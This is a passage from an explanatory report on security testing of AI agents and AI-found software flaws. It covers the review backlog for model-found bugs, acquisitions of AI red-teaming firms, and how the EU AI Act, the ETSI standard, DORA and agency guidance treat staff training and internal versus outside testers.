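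Much of the delay comes before the repair. Anthropic (2026) pays six outside security firms to reproduce the findings and judge their severity. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17% of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had passed 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers and sent another 3,225 without this check. It describes human review as the limiting step and acknowledges that it has not reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to handle them. Anthropic also offered open-source projects free scans, but maintainers who accept unchecked results have to do the review themselves (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

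The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, shows how this looks to an organisation that doesn't build models. Cornelißen reports that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" findings in May. He spent hours checking them, and one turned out to be a vulnerability, of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

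Stenberg's experience doesn't directly contradict the 94.2%. That figure covers only findings that an outside firm has reviewed, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer may choose not to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model. The outside firms check whether a bug exists, while Stenberg also checks whether it endangers curl users. For instance, the shop could reject a tester's report that its agent reveals delivery times, because those times are already on its website.

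Severity ratings differ for similar reasons. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers have some reason to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know which parts of a program an attacker can reach. A client that accepts every outside rating will spend time on the wrong repairs.

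Companies that use the same models on their own code seem to repair flaws faster. Anthropic reported in May that a release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies have paid engineers who know the code and can release a fix without persuading anyone outside the company. However, Anthropic selected these success stories, and a count of patches doesn't show how many flaws remain.

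Outsiders can do better by sending fewer and better reports. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search, covering 15 open-source projects, and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He credits checking each finding and attaching a proof that the maintainer can reproduce. He is describing his own service, and the sample is too small to be conclusive, but his explanation fits curl's experience. When the shop buys a test, it should reserve developers' time for repairs before the testers start. If its developers can repair five flaws a month, forty findings will take them eight months, so the testers should prove that each finding is real and list the most damaging ones first.

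### When the outside specialist changes hands

A client that relies on a specialist firm also depends on the firm's owner. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested and protected AI models, in 2024. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025, and later that year Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, known for its defences against prompt injection. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes an open-source tool that developers use to attack their own AI applications.

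These purchases create conflicts of interest, though they don't show that the quality of testing has fallen. A large owner can also pay for more research and round-the-clock support. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point all sell products that filter what goes into and out of AI systems, so testers who work for them have a reason to recommend their employer's filter even when a simpler repair would do. Promptfoo's conflict concerns OpenAI's models, because developers can use its tool to compare them with competitors' models. A customer that uses such a comparison to choose a model should repeat it with another supplier's tool.

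A new owner may also merge the specialist's product into a larger package, leaving a small customer to buy more than it needs or look elsewhere. The testers who know the customer's agent may leave. The customer can require in its contract notice of a sale, the right to cancel, and the return or deletion of reports about flaws it hasn't yet fixed. It should also keep its attack scripts in a form that runs without the supplier's product. Open-source tools make this easier because customers can keep using the version they have, though somebody will need to add new attacks.

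Many buyers seem to ask suppliers little about security. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, reports that 75% of organisations in Cobalt's research ranked third-party software as a top risk, yet 86% deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing. That proof matters for security products too. A filter that reads every customer's e-mail before it reaches the refund agent handles both untrusted content and private data, so the shop should ask the vendor who last tried to break into the filter and whether the weaknesses they found were fixed.

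## Laws and standards that require training or outside testing

Laws and regulators limit some organisations' choice between training their own staff and paying outsiders. As of late 2026, EU law requires companies that build or use AI systems to take some action on training, but it requires only some financial firms to hire outside testers. Most other texts on securing AI are voluntary.

### The AI literacy duty

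Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems and release them under their own name, and to deployers, which use AI systems in their work. A company that builds an agent to serve its own customers is usually both. Until July 2026, the article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", roughly the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

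The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Companies must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers explain in the preamble that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and added to the burden on smaller ones. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

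Companies still have to consider what their staff already know and where they will use the system. A developer who connects an agent to a payment system should get more training than a colleague who drafts letters with a chatbot. But Article 4 doesn't mention security or prescribe a course, and companies can teach their own staff. For most employees, GitHub's free game and an hour on the company's rules would probably count as suitable measures. The European Commission has to publish practical examples, which should make it easier to judge what counts.

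### Voluntary standards for AI security

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers security training much more directly. Organisations that follow it include AI security in their training, update the content regularly and tailor it to each person's role. They also train developers in secure coding and system design for AI. These provisions use the word "shall", which the Code defines as a requirement of a voluntary code. A company can therefore ignore them without breaking the law, but it can't then claim to follow the Code.

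The European standards body ETSI turned the Code into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which repeats the training provisions almost word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Adoption makes it a national standard but not a law, though a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. ETSI has also published guidance on checking whether a system conforms. The British government plans to update its Code to match the standard, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

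Both texts let the employer decide how long the training lasts and who teaches it. They also don't specify what developers should be able to do afterwards, so a half-day lecture that never mentions an agent's tools might comply. An employer would have to find learning goals elsewhere, for example by adapting the NICE framework's role descriptions.

Both texts require a security assessment before release but only recommend using "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". They don't define "independent", so an internal team that had no part in building the agent could arguably qualify. Companies that use an outside provider have to check its suitability first, which is hard for a buyer that knows little about agents.

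### When financial firms must hire outsiders

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, is binding and much more specific. It covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. Most of these firms must require all employees and senior managers to take security awareness and resilience training, at a level that suits each person's job. Where appropriate, they must also include their technology suppliers in the training. The article on training doesn't mention AI, so a bank could comply without teaching its developers about prompt injection.

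At least once a year, a firm must test all systems that support a "critical or important" function. The testers must be independent, but they can be employees if the firm gives them enough resources and avoids conflicts of interest. The developer who wrote an agent's payment tool shouldn't test it, but a colleague from a separate security team could. DORA exempts the smallest firms from these rules.

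Firms must also fix the weaknesses that tests find and confirm that each fix is complete. FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator, lists proof of these fixes among the evidence that supervisors expect. This requirement could matter more than the choice of tester, because many findings from tests of AI applications go unfixed.

The most important financial firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. An outside intelligence provider works out who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on live systems, without warning the staff who defend them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which firms must do this, including payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years and banks whose failure could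 threaten the financial system. Authorities can excuse a firm if its risks don't justify a test.

Unlike an ordinary penetration test, a threat-led test covers the firm's people, processes and technology, and its attack phase should last at least twelve weeks. If the bank has an agent, the testers may break in through it, or they may find an easier route and leave the agent untested.

A firm can use its own employees for threat-led tests only if its supervisor approves and has checked their resources and independence. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lawmakers wanted firms to be able to use resources they already have. Even then, the firm must hire outsiders for every third test, which means once every nine years if it tests every three years. Adding a consultant to an internal team doesn't satisfy the rule, because the Commission counts mixed teams as internal.

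Euro-area banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) classes as "significant" may use only outside testers. The ECB can also change how often these banks test, according to its guide (ECB, 2025).

The Commission requires an outside testing team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire people who fall short if it takes and records steps to reduce the risk. The required skills range from writing exploits to physical break-ins but don't include AI. A team could therefore meet every condition without having attacked an agent, so a bank that wants its agent tested properly has to ask for that experience itself.

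### Rules for model developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also provides for outside evaluation, but only for developers of the most capable models. Developers that sign the code agree to let qualified independent evaluators examine models that could cause large-scale harm. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

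A firm that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model doesn't normally take on this commitment. The firm also can't treat the developer's evaluation as a test of its own agent, because the evaluators never saw the agent's tools or permissions.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published non-binding guidance on AI agents. The agencies advise organisations to build AI literacy and to use only components that the system's owner fully understands. Few companies that install add-on skills from a public registry could meet that standard.

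They recommend third-party reviews for systems with powerful permissions. They also recommend penetration tests and red teaming of agents' behavior, but don't specify whether employees or outsiders should do this testing.

Their most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. An agent that pays refunds or opens customers' accounts would be hard to reconcile with this advice, however well its developers were trained.

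### Do most frameworks require an outside assessment?

Synack, which sells independent third-party assessments, claims in *Considering Build vs. Buy for AI Pentesting?* that most compliance frameworks require them and that most auditors won't accept an internal tool as a substitute. It names PCI DSS for payment cards, SOC 2 for service companies, ISO 27001 for security management and FedRAMP for cloud services used by the US government.

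In Europe, DORA requires significant banks to use outside testers for threat-led tests, but these banks are a small group. For yearly tests, it lets financial firms use independent employees. ETSI and the UK government recommend independent testers but don't require them.

Synack's examples do not clearly separate auditing an organisation from trying to break into its systems. An outside accountant has to write a SOC 2 report, and an outside body normally issues an ISO 27001 certificate, but these auditors can accept a penetration test that the company's own staff carried out. PCI DSS explicitly allows qualified internal testers if they are organisationally independent. FedRAMP fits Synack's claim best, because it has traditionally relied on accredited outside assessors who do the testing themselves.

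Synack also refers to "most enterprise security policies". These are private, so the claim is hard to check, but large customers may well insist on an outside test even where no law does. Before assuming it needs an outside test, a company should ask its auditor or customer which clause requires one. A company that wrongly believes it must pay for outside tests might decide against an internal team that would have saved it money.

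### A bank and a small software firm

Suppose a significant euro-area bank and an EU software firm with 20 employees each build a customer-service agent on another company's model.

| Source of the duty | Significant bank | Small software firm | Can internal staff do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Must support AI literacy | Must support AI literacy | Yes |
| DORA, training | Compulsory for all employees and senior managers | Not directly bound | Yes |
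| DORA, yearly tests | Required if the agent supports a critical or important function | Not directly bound | Yes, if they are independent |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Normally every three years, and may include the agent | Not directly bound | No, for a significant bank |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Yes for training; independent testers recommended |
| Agencies' guidance | Advice | Advice | Yes, apart from third-party reviews |

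The bank's testing duties depend largely on what the agent can do. The yearly testing duty may not cover an agent that only explains opening hours, but one that can block cards or move money probably supports a critical or important function. The bank remains responsible even if the company that supplies the model takes part in the tests.

A smaller bank that doesn't have to do threat-led testing could meet all its DORA testing duties with its own staff, if some of them are independent of the agent's developers. A bank with only one or two specialists may have to hire outsiders, because those specialists probably helped design the agent.

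Article 4 is the only one of these duties that applies directly to the software firm, and the firm can meet it without hiring anyone. But if the firm sells its agent to the bank, it becomes a technology supplier, and the bank may ask it to join staff training and take part in a threat-led test. The firm's first compulsory outside test is therefore more likely to come from a customer's contract than from a law.

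Either company could face stricter rules if it gave the agent more to do. An agent that assessed whether customers should get a loan would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for such systems.

### Meeting a duty and being secure

After a threat-led test, the authority gives the bank an attestation that the test followed the rules, not that the bank can resist an attack. A bank can receive one even if the testers reached every target, once it has submitted a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs.

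Mandatory training has a similar weakness, because an employer can easily prove that people attended but not that they learned. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had recently taken the mandatory annual course fell for fake phishing messages about as often as other employees.

A yearly test can also go out of date quickly. If the bank tests its agent in March and adds a payment tool in April, the new tool could run for eleven months before the next scheduled test. FMA expects extra tests after larger changes, and ETSI recommends testing a major update as if it were a new version. But someone at the bank has to recognise that a change is large. A developer can give an agent access to every customer's account by editing one line of its settings, and may not consider that a major update.

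Even a recent and thorough test can miss a serious flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluation methods only partly reflect real conditions, and that small changes in wording can alter their results. They conclude that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible where these gaps remain. A bank that has met all its testing requirements still needs a daily limit on how much its agent can transfer.
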